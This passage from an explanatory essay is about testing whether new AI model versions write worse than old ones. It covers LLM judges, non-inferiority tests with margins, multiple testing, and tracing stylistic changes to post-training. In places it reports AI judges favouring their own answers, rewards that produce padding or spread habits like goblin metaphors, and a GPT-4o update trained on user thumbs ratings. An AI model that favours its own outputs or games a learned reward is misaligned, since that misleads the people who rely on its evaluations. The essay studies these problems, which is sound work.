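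A judge model's internal activity can also contain better information about writing quality than its score does. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two models' fluency scores for summaries agreed with experts' scores less than chance would predict, probably in part because the models gave much lower scores than the experts did. Simple statistical programs predicted the experts' fluency scores moderately well from the models' internal activity, with an agreement of .42 to .60. A tester with an open-weight judge and some expert scores might therefore learn more from the judge's internal activity than from its scores.

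### Damaging good prose on purpose

For prose, the closest thing to an answer key is a text that someone has deliberately made worse. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, took passages from novels by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell and damaged each in six ways. The vocabulary version of the opening of *Beloved*, for instance, replaced "spiteful" with "mean". The model DeepSeek R1 scored every version out of ten in each of five runs:

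| Damage | Average loss in points |
|---|---|
| Common synonyms for unusual words | 0.41 |
| Imagery and sensory detail removed | 0.56 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 |
| Neutral, generic voice | 2.34 |
| Sentence structure simplified or broken up | 2.78 |
| All of these together | 5.64 |

The averages don't show how much the effect varied between authors. A generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4. Scores from a second model, QwQ, also fell least for changes to vocabulary, but they fell more for voice than for structure. Both models date from early 2025 or before, so current judges may respond differently.

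DeepSeek R1 often praised precise word choice in its explanations, but its scores hardly changed when the words did. A judge's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of what its scores depend on. If a new version of a model chose duller words but kept the same sentence structure, a judge like this might give it almost the same scores as the old version. That would be a fault only if the duller words lowered readers' scores more than the judge's, and Moëll had no readers score the passages. The edits may also have differed in size, since replacing a few words changes a passage less than rewriting all its sentences.

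Another drawback of famous passages is that the model may recognize them. In a related test on 30 texts, the name of the author or work appeared in the model's reasoning for six, all of them literature or well-known journalism. Its scores for the damaged passages may therefore have depended partly on the author's reputation, although reputation didn't prevent the large losses.

Before comparing versions, a tester should check the judge by damaging the old version's answers in the ways users complain about, for instance by adding a slogan to the end or needless qualifications throughout. Readers and the judge would then score the original and damaged answers. If the slogans lower readers' scores by 0.5 points and the judge's by only 0.1, and slogans are the new version's main fault, the judge will miss about four-fifths of the decline. The damage should be slight, because a judge that detects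 severe damage to a novelist's prose may still miss small differences between two competent versions.

### When the judge is related to the new version

Companies also use judges to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. If the judge favours metaphors, the new version will use more of them, just as a reward that rises with length can produce padding. A company that then tested the new version with the same judge would repeat the mistake OpenAI made with GPT-4o, when it used thumbs ratings to help both train and approve an update.

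Switching to another company's judge helps only if its preferences differ from the first one's. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a finding that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Experiments by Nik Khah and Bahreini showed that post-training makes prose more predictable, and flat prose is one of the main complaints about new versions. Judges with this preference would reward the change that users dislike, and even a large panel of them could do so unanimously.

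A judge can also favor a version it didn't help train. Suppose two versions write equally well, but the new one, acting as the judge, chooses its own answers 54% of the time. With 200 comparisons, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the tester may dismiss the result as noise. With 5,000 comparisons, which a judge makes affordable, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the new version appears clearly better.

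The tester can look for this bias by having the old version judge the same pairs. If each version chooses its own answers 54% of the time, neither result is strong evidence about quality. If both choose the new version's answers, a preference for their own style can't explain the agreement, though both may have learned the same preferences from the same company's rewards. The tester should then have readers judge a random sample of the pairs without knowing which version wrote which answer. Outsiders seldom know which judges helped to train a model, so a company that cites a judge's verdict on its own new version should say whether that judge, or a closely related model, supplied any of the rewards.

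## Deciding that a version is worse and that post-training caused it

If the difference between two versions' scores could easily be chance, the tester reports "no significant difference". Small tests miss most declines, so this result doesn't show that the new version writes as well as the old one, although readers often conclude that it does. In the earlier design with 200 prompts split among ten raters, the difference between two versions had a standard error of 0.107 on a 5-point scale. If the new version were 0.2 points worse, that test would find a significant difference only 46% of the time. With 20 prompts, each read by all ten raters, the figure would be 16%, so a company can easily get a result of "no significant difference" by testing very little.

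When OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o, users protested that its successors lacked its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two newer models on 14 scripted conversations about distress and loneliness, running each conversation five times per model and using a judge model to score the replies from 1 to 10. Empathy averaged 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. The three models' scores did not differ significantly (p = .115), and the paper concludes that empathy did not change.

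The p-value can't support that conclusion, but the published averages and standard deviations come closer to supporting it. If the 70 conversations per model were independent, the difference of 0.10 would have a standard error of 0.12, and a loss of more than 0.1 points would be unlikely. But the 70 conversations were five runs of each of 14 scenarios, and if the runs of each scenario gave nearly the same score, the data could be compatible with a loss of about 0.3 points. The users had also called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", and a stilted reply can still recognise and validate someone's feelings well enough to score 9.

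### The non-inferiority test

A *non-inferiority test* asks whether the new version is worse by no more than a margin that the tester fixed in advance. Medical researchers use such tests when a new drug has some other advantage, such as a lower price, and they need to know only that it isn't meaningfully worse than the standard one. With m for the margin, *Multiple testing* (2026) sets out the two hypotheses:

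- assumed until the data rule it out: true score of new − true score of old ≤ −m
- to be shown: true score of new − true score of old > −m

The usual test starts by assuming that the versions are equal, so weak data leave that assumption standing. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming an unacceptable loss, so weak data count against the new version. In practice, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the tester checks whether the lower confidence bound lies above −m:

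**observed difference − 1.645 × standard error > −m**

The figure 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the new version scores 0.05 points lower than the old one. With the standard error of 0.107, the bound is −0.05 − 0.18, or −0.23. A loss of more than 0.2 is still plausible, so the tester hasn't shown that the new version is safe to release. Doubling both the prompts and the raters cuts the standard error to 0.076. If the observed drop stays the same, the bound moves to −0.17, which is within the margin.

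| Observed change | Standard error | Lower bound | Usual test | Non-inferiority, margin 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.107 | −0.23 | No significant difference | Not shown |
| −0.05 | 0.076 | −0.17 | No significant difference | Shown |
| −0.05 | 0.020 | −0.08 | Significantly worse | Shown |
| −0.50 | 0.107 | −0.68 | Significantly worse | Not shown |

In the first row, the tester needs more data to tell whether the new version is worse. In the third row, a very precise test detects a loss too small to matter. In the last row, even the upper bound is −0.32, so the loss almost certainly exceeds the margin.

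If the versions were equally good, the new one would pass the larger test 84% of the time and the smaller test 59%. A company that expects its new version to be as good as the old one therefore has a reason to pay for more raters. Halving the margin to 0.1 would require four times as many prompts and raters for the same chance of passing.

The tester must also choose the confidence level in advance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, uses a stricter one-sided level of 2.5%, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96. At that level, the bound in the second row would be −0.199, and the new version would barely pass.

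### Who should set the margin

A company that wants to release a new version benefits from a wide margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* recommends deriving the margin from the smallest difference that matters in practice, and using a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences. For prose, a tester could find that difference by giving users pairs of answers whose scores differ by known amounts. If users start to mind at a gap of 0.2, 0.2 is too wide a margin, and 0.15 would be easier to defend.

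Another approach is to compare the margin with an improvement that people already value. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests compressed copies of models that write code, and allows a loss of 3 percentage points. The smallest gain from moving up to a model about twice the size was 5.2 points, so the permitted loss is smaller than a gain that people use more memory and energy to get. The paper also checks other margins, which is good practice, but its verdicts stay the same only between 2.6 and 3.1 points, so some of them depend on the exact margin chosen.

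Choosing the margin after seeing the results makes the test meaningless. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of claims that compressed models match the originals, accepts a tolerance only if it "could have been written down before the evaluation was run". A company that sees a bound of −0.23 and then declares losses up to 0.25 acceptable has guaranteed that its new version passes.

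The company knows its own costs, but users bear any loss in writing quality, so an outside evaluator or a panel of users would be a better judge of how large a loss is acceptable. At a minimum, the company should publish its margin before the test, and the difference and standard error afterwards. Users could then apply their own margins to the result, perhaps 0.1 for a novelist and 0.4 for someone who uses the model for meeting notes.

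Even with a sensible margin, small losses can add up over several updates. *TAME* (2026) measured this kind of drift in a program that repeatedly edited a prompt, keeping each edit that scored better on a small sample. In 7 of 10 runs, the prompt in use at some point scored more than 0.02 below an earlier one, a drop of more than half the average total gain of 0.037. When an edit had to improve the score by at least one standard error, no run fell that far, and the final gain was about the same. A company could likewise require each new model version to show an improvement.

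### A large loss inside a small average

A new version can pass on its overall score and still be much worse in one respect. Similarly, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) notes that an update can raise a model's average accuracy while some previously correct answers become incorrect.

The clearest example involves emotional support, where the way a model responds matters at least as much as the facts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, compared 49 models from eight families. Another model, GPT-5.5, played a person in distress and exchanged three turns with each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the conversation twice on nine qualities, each on a 10-point scale. One was advice restraint, which means holding back advice that the person hasn't asked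 for. GPT-4.1 and its successor GPT-5 had 26 usable scenarios in common:

| Quality | Change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Advice restraint | −2.44 |
| Not contradicting itself | −0.77 |
| Stable persona | −0.27 |
| Naming feelings accurately | −0.21 |
| Matching the person's emotional tone | −0.15 |
| Handling of risk | +0.06 |
| Following changes in emotion | +0.15 |
| Responding to specifics | +0.23 |
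| Recalling earlier remarks | +0.56 |
| **Average of the nine** | **−0.32** |

The 95% confidence interval for the change in advice restraint runs from −3.17 to −1.67. This drop is hard to see in the average mainly because averaging divides it by nine. It accounts for 0.27 of the 0.32-point fall in the average, and the other eight changes almost cancel out. A company that tested only the average, with a margin of half a point, might well have approved GPT-5.

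In one conversation, a man said he didn't need a script for a team huddle, and GPT-5 replied with three bullet points of things to do. In another, an adult son complained that his mother gave his sister money and hung up on him. GPT-5 sympathised and then listed ways to handle it, while GPT-4.1 only sympathised. These were among the most extreme cases, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's manner would suit someone who wanted advice.

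Keeman and Keeman's overall score also hid a loss. It rose from 9.07 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini even though the score for safe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28, because recognition of crises improved by more and carried more weight. The two studies measured different things, although both seem to show that newer models advise too freely. Huang and colleagues' judge scored advice restraint and gave GPT-4o only 4.13, less than GPT-5's 5.91. Keeman and Keeman's judge penalised advice that should come from a professional, and GPT-4o did very well by that standard.

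### How far to trust the judges

The size of GPT-5's decline depends on the judge. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, which come from different companies than the original judge, score GPT-5's conversations. These two judges gave it between 8.1 and 8.5 for advice restraint, while the original judge gave it 5.9. The scale stops at 10, so by their scores GPT-5 fell at most 1.9 points from GPT-4.1. Scoring each conversation twice with one judge did little to address this, because scores from different judges differed about 15 times as much as repeat scores from the same judge.

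The judges also used one of the scales in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 222 conversations at least 8 for self-contradiction, and GPT-5.4 scored 218 of those below 3. Apparently the instructions were unclear about whether a high score meant many contradictions or none. Huang and colleagues dropped self-contradiction from their main set of qualities, but the nine-part average includes it.

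Evidence that the scores reflect human opinion is weak. On 64 real support conversations between people, the judges' scores correlated at about .40 with the participants' own ratings, and at only .15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. Huang and colleagues point out that people agree poorly with one another about such conversations, at around .45, so a low correlation was to be expected. But that doesn't make the judges' scores a better guide to what people think. No people rated GPT-4.1's and GPT-5's conversations on these scales, so the study shows a marked change in behaviour but not how much users minded it.

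### A regression that disappeared

An earlier draft of the same paper reported that advice restraint had also fallen in Anthropic's Claude models, by 0.63 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, based on only four scenarios that the two versions shared. When Huang and colleagues ran both versions on the same 30 scenarios, Opus 4.7 scored 0.30 points higher on advice restraint. It improved on all nine qualities, by 0.21 points on average.

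The scores in the larger sample suggest that an average over four scenarios has a standard error of about 0.6, so a fall of 0.63 could easily be chance. The confidence interval for the corrected result is −0.13 to +0.75, so the improvement might be chance too, but the interval excludes a loss of 0.2. By this judge's scores, Opus 4.7 would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.2, even at the stricter level.

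### Testing many qualities at once

A tester who looks at enough qualities will find a decline somewhere. Huang and colleagues examined 22 updates on nine qualities, or 198 comparisons. If no model had changed, about ten of these would still have been significant at the usual 5% level.

A simulation tested whether GPT-5's drop could be just the largest of 198 chance differences. It generated sets of 198 comparisons in which nothing had really changed. In half of the sets, the largest change was at least 1.71 points, but only 13 sets in 5,000 contained a change as large as GPT-5's 2.44. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-5's drop, but it could easily explain a drop of 1.7 points picked out of the same table. The simulation gave every comparison as much noise as the one between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which was probably too much and so makes real drops harder to confirm.

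The right correction for multiple tests depends on the claim. To say that a version is worse on at least one of nine qualities, a tester can divide the 5% level by nine and require p < .0056 for each. The tester can say that it isn't worse on any of them only if it passes nine non-inferiority tests. These tests need no correction, because one failure is enough to block the claim. But good versions will often fail. If an equally good version has an 84% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 21% chance of passing all nine. Scores for different qualities usually rise and fall together, which raises that chance, but a company would still do better to name two or three qualities in advance and test those thoroughly.

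### Asking the new version to behave like the old one

A decline in default behaviour may or may not involve a loss of ability. To test this, Huang and colleagues reran the scenarios with one added system-prompt instruction to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked. GPT-5's score for advice restraint rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, above the 8.27 that GPT-4.1 scored without the instruction. GPT-4.1's score rose by only 0.75, which could be chance. The judges from other companies also scored GPT-5 higher with the instruction, but by only 1.67 and 1.50 points.

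The result suggests that GPT-5's default behavior had changed, because one sentence of instructions couldn't have restored a lost ability to listen. GPT-5 offered unsolicited advice in 35% of its turns, compared with 18% for GPT-4.1, which fits this explanation.

A large gain from the instruction shows that a model can do something it doesn't usually do, but not whether an earlier version did it by default. GPT-4o gained even more, 4.20 points, although its default had always been poor. It is more useful to compare the two versions' scores with the instruction. GPT-4.1 scored 9.02 and GPT-5 scored 9.32, so there is no sign of lost ability.

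The same test would work for prose if the instruction were to write plainly and avoid slogans, but it can't show why a default changed. Huang and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness went too far, which they rightly call a hypothesis.

### Isolating post-training

A new version may have a different base model, different post-training, a new system prompt and new serving software, and any of these could change its prose. To find out whether post-training is responsible, a company would have to do the following:

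1. Start from one base model, and save a copy, called a checkpoint, after each stage of post-training.
2. Give every checkpoint the same prompts, with the same system prompt, serving software and sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words.
3. Find the stage at which the scores fall.
4. Train again from the same starting point with one data set or reward signal removed, and compare the result with the full version.

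The last step should be to remove changes from the full combination rather than test each one separately, because changes that look beneficial alone can do harm together. OpenAI believes this happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Repeating the full training run would also help, since two runs of the same training process can produce somewhat different models.

Li and colleagues carried out the first three steps with OLMo 32B and found that style changed along with topic and emotion. The base model's stories varied about six times as much in style as the human ones. That ratio fell to 0.84 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.49 after training on preferences. The first drop is hard to interpret because it combines the effects of training and prompt format. The base model continued a text, while the later checkpoints received a chat message asking for a continuation. The format stayed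 the same between the later checkpoints, so training is the likely cause of the second drop.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, went further by comparing three ways of training the same small base model, Olmo 3 7B. The Think models learned from reasoning written by two other models, and the Instruct models from a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero models skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at the same settings, and a program measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

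| | Supervised fine-tuning | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The same type of training did very different amounts of damage depending on the data. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and had regained some variety. The RL-Zero result also counts against Friedman's claim that rewards for code flatten prose, because several of these models trained on code or mathematics alone, and the group lost little variety on average. But like the OLMo 32B result, this is limited evidence about commercial models.

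Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers lost variety because the models reason before they answer. Turning that reasoning off made stories slightly more varied but otherwise recovered almost no variety, so the loss came from what the models had learned and not from the format of their answers.

A judge model preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of pairs, even though 16 stories written for one prompt had become much more alike. The Think models used more varied phrasing than the base model, so counting distinct phrases would have wrongly suggested that their stories had become more varied. Neither Karouzos and colleagues nor Li and colleagues asked readers to judge the writing, and neither study removed a single reward signal to see what changed.

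### What only the company can trace

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a nearly complete account of how its models began to put goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The company later noticed that two-thirds of the mentions came from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of all responses.

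OpenAI's researchers then compared answers from the reinforcement learning stage that used creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with creature words in 76% of the data sets. As training went on, the use of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy personality to the rest of the model, and that later training on the model's own answers had helped it spread.

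This is strong evidence that post-training changed the prose, and the reward involved was for playfulness, not code. It falls short of the fourth step above because OpenAI published no comparison between two models that differed only in this reward. It also doesn't show that the writing got worse. OpenAI thought a single goblin could be charming, and readers would have to judge how many are too many.

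Outsiders couldn't have done most of this. They can't see the reward signals, the answers a model wrote during training or the full record of what users receive, and they can't retrain a commercial model. But they can send requests to dated versions through an API, which lets software use a model directly. They can give both versions the same prompts and system prompt, keep the settings that the company exposes the same, and collect several answers to each prompt. They can also run the instruction test.

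Evaluators can also change one setting at a time. Huang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in each of 11 models. With reasoning on, none was significantly worse at holding back advice, and three were significantly better. They therefore withdrew their earlier claim that reasoning before answering makes models worse at this. They had based that claim on three reasoning models that scored about two points below their chat counterparts, but these were different models and could have differed in many other ways.

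API users can't control the hardware or serving software, and the API's models may behave differently from those in the company's app, which has its own system prompt. Old versions also become unavailable. By May 2026, Huang and colleagues could no longer access five earlier Claude models they wanted to use as judges. An outsider who finds a decline under fixed conditions can usually conclude only that the model or its serving has changed. If the company confirms that both versions share a base model and that it served them the same way, post-training becomes the most likely cause.
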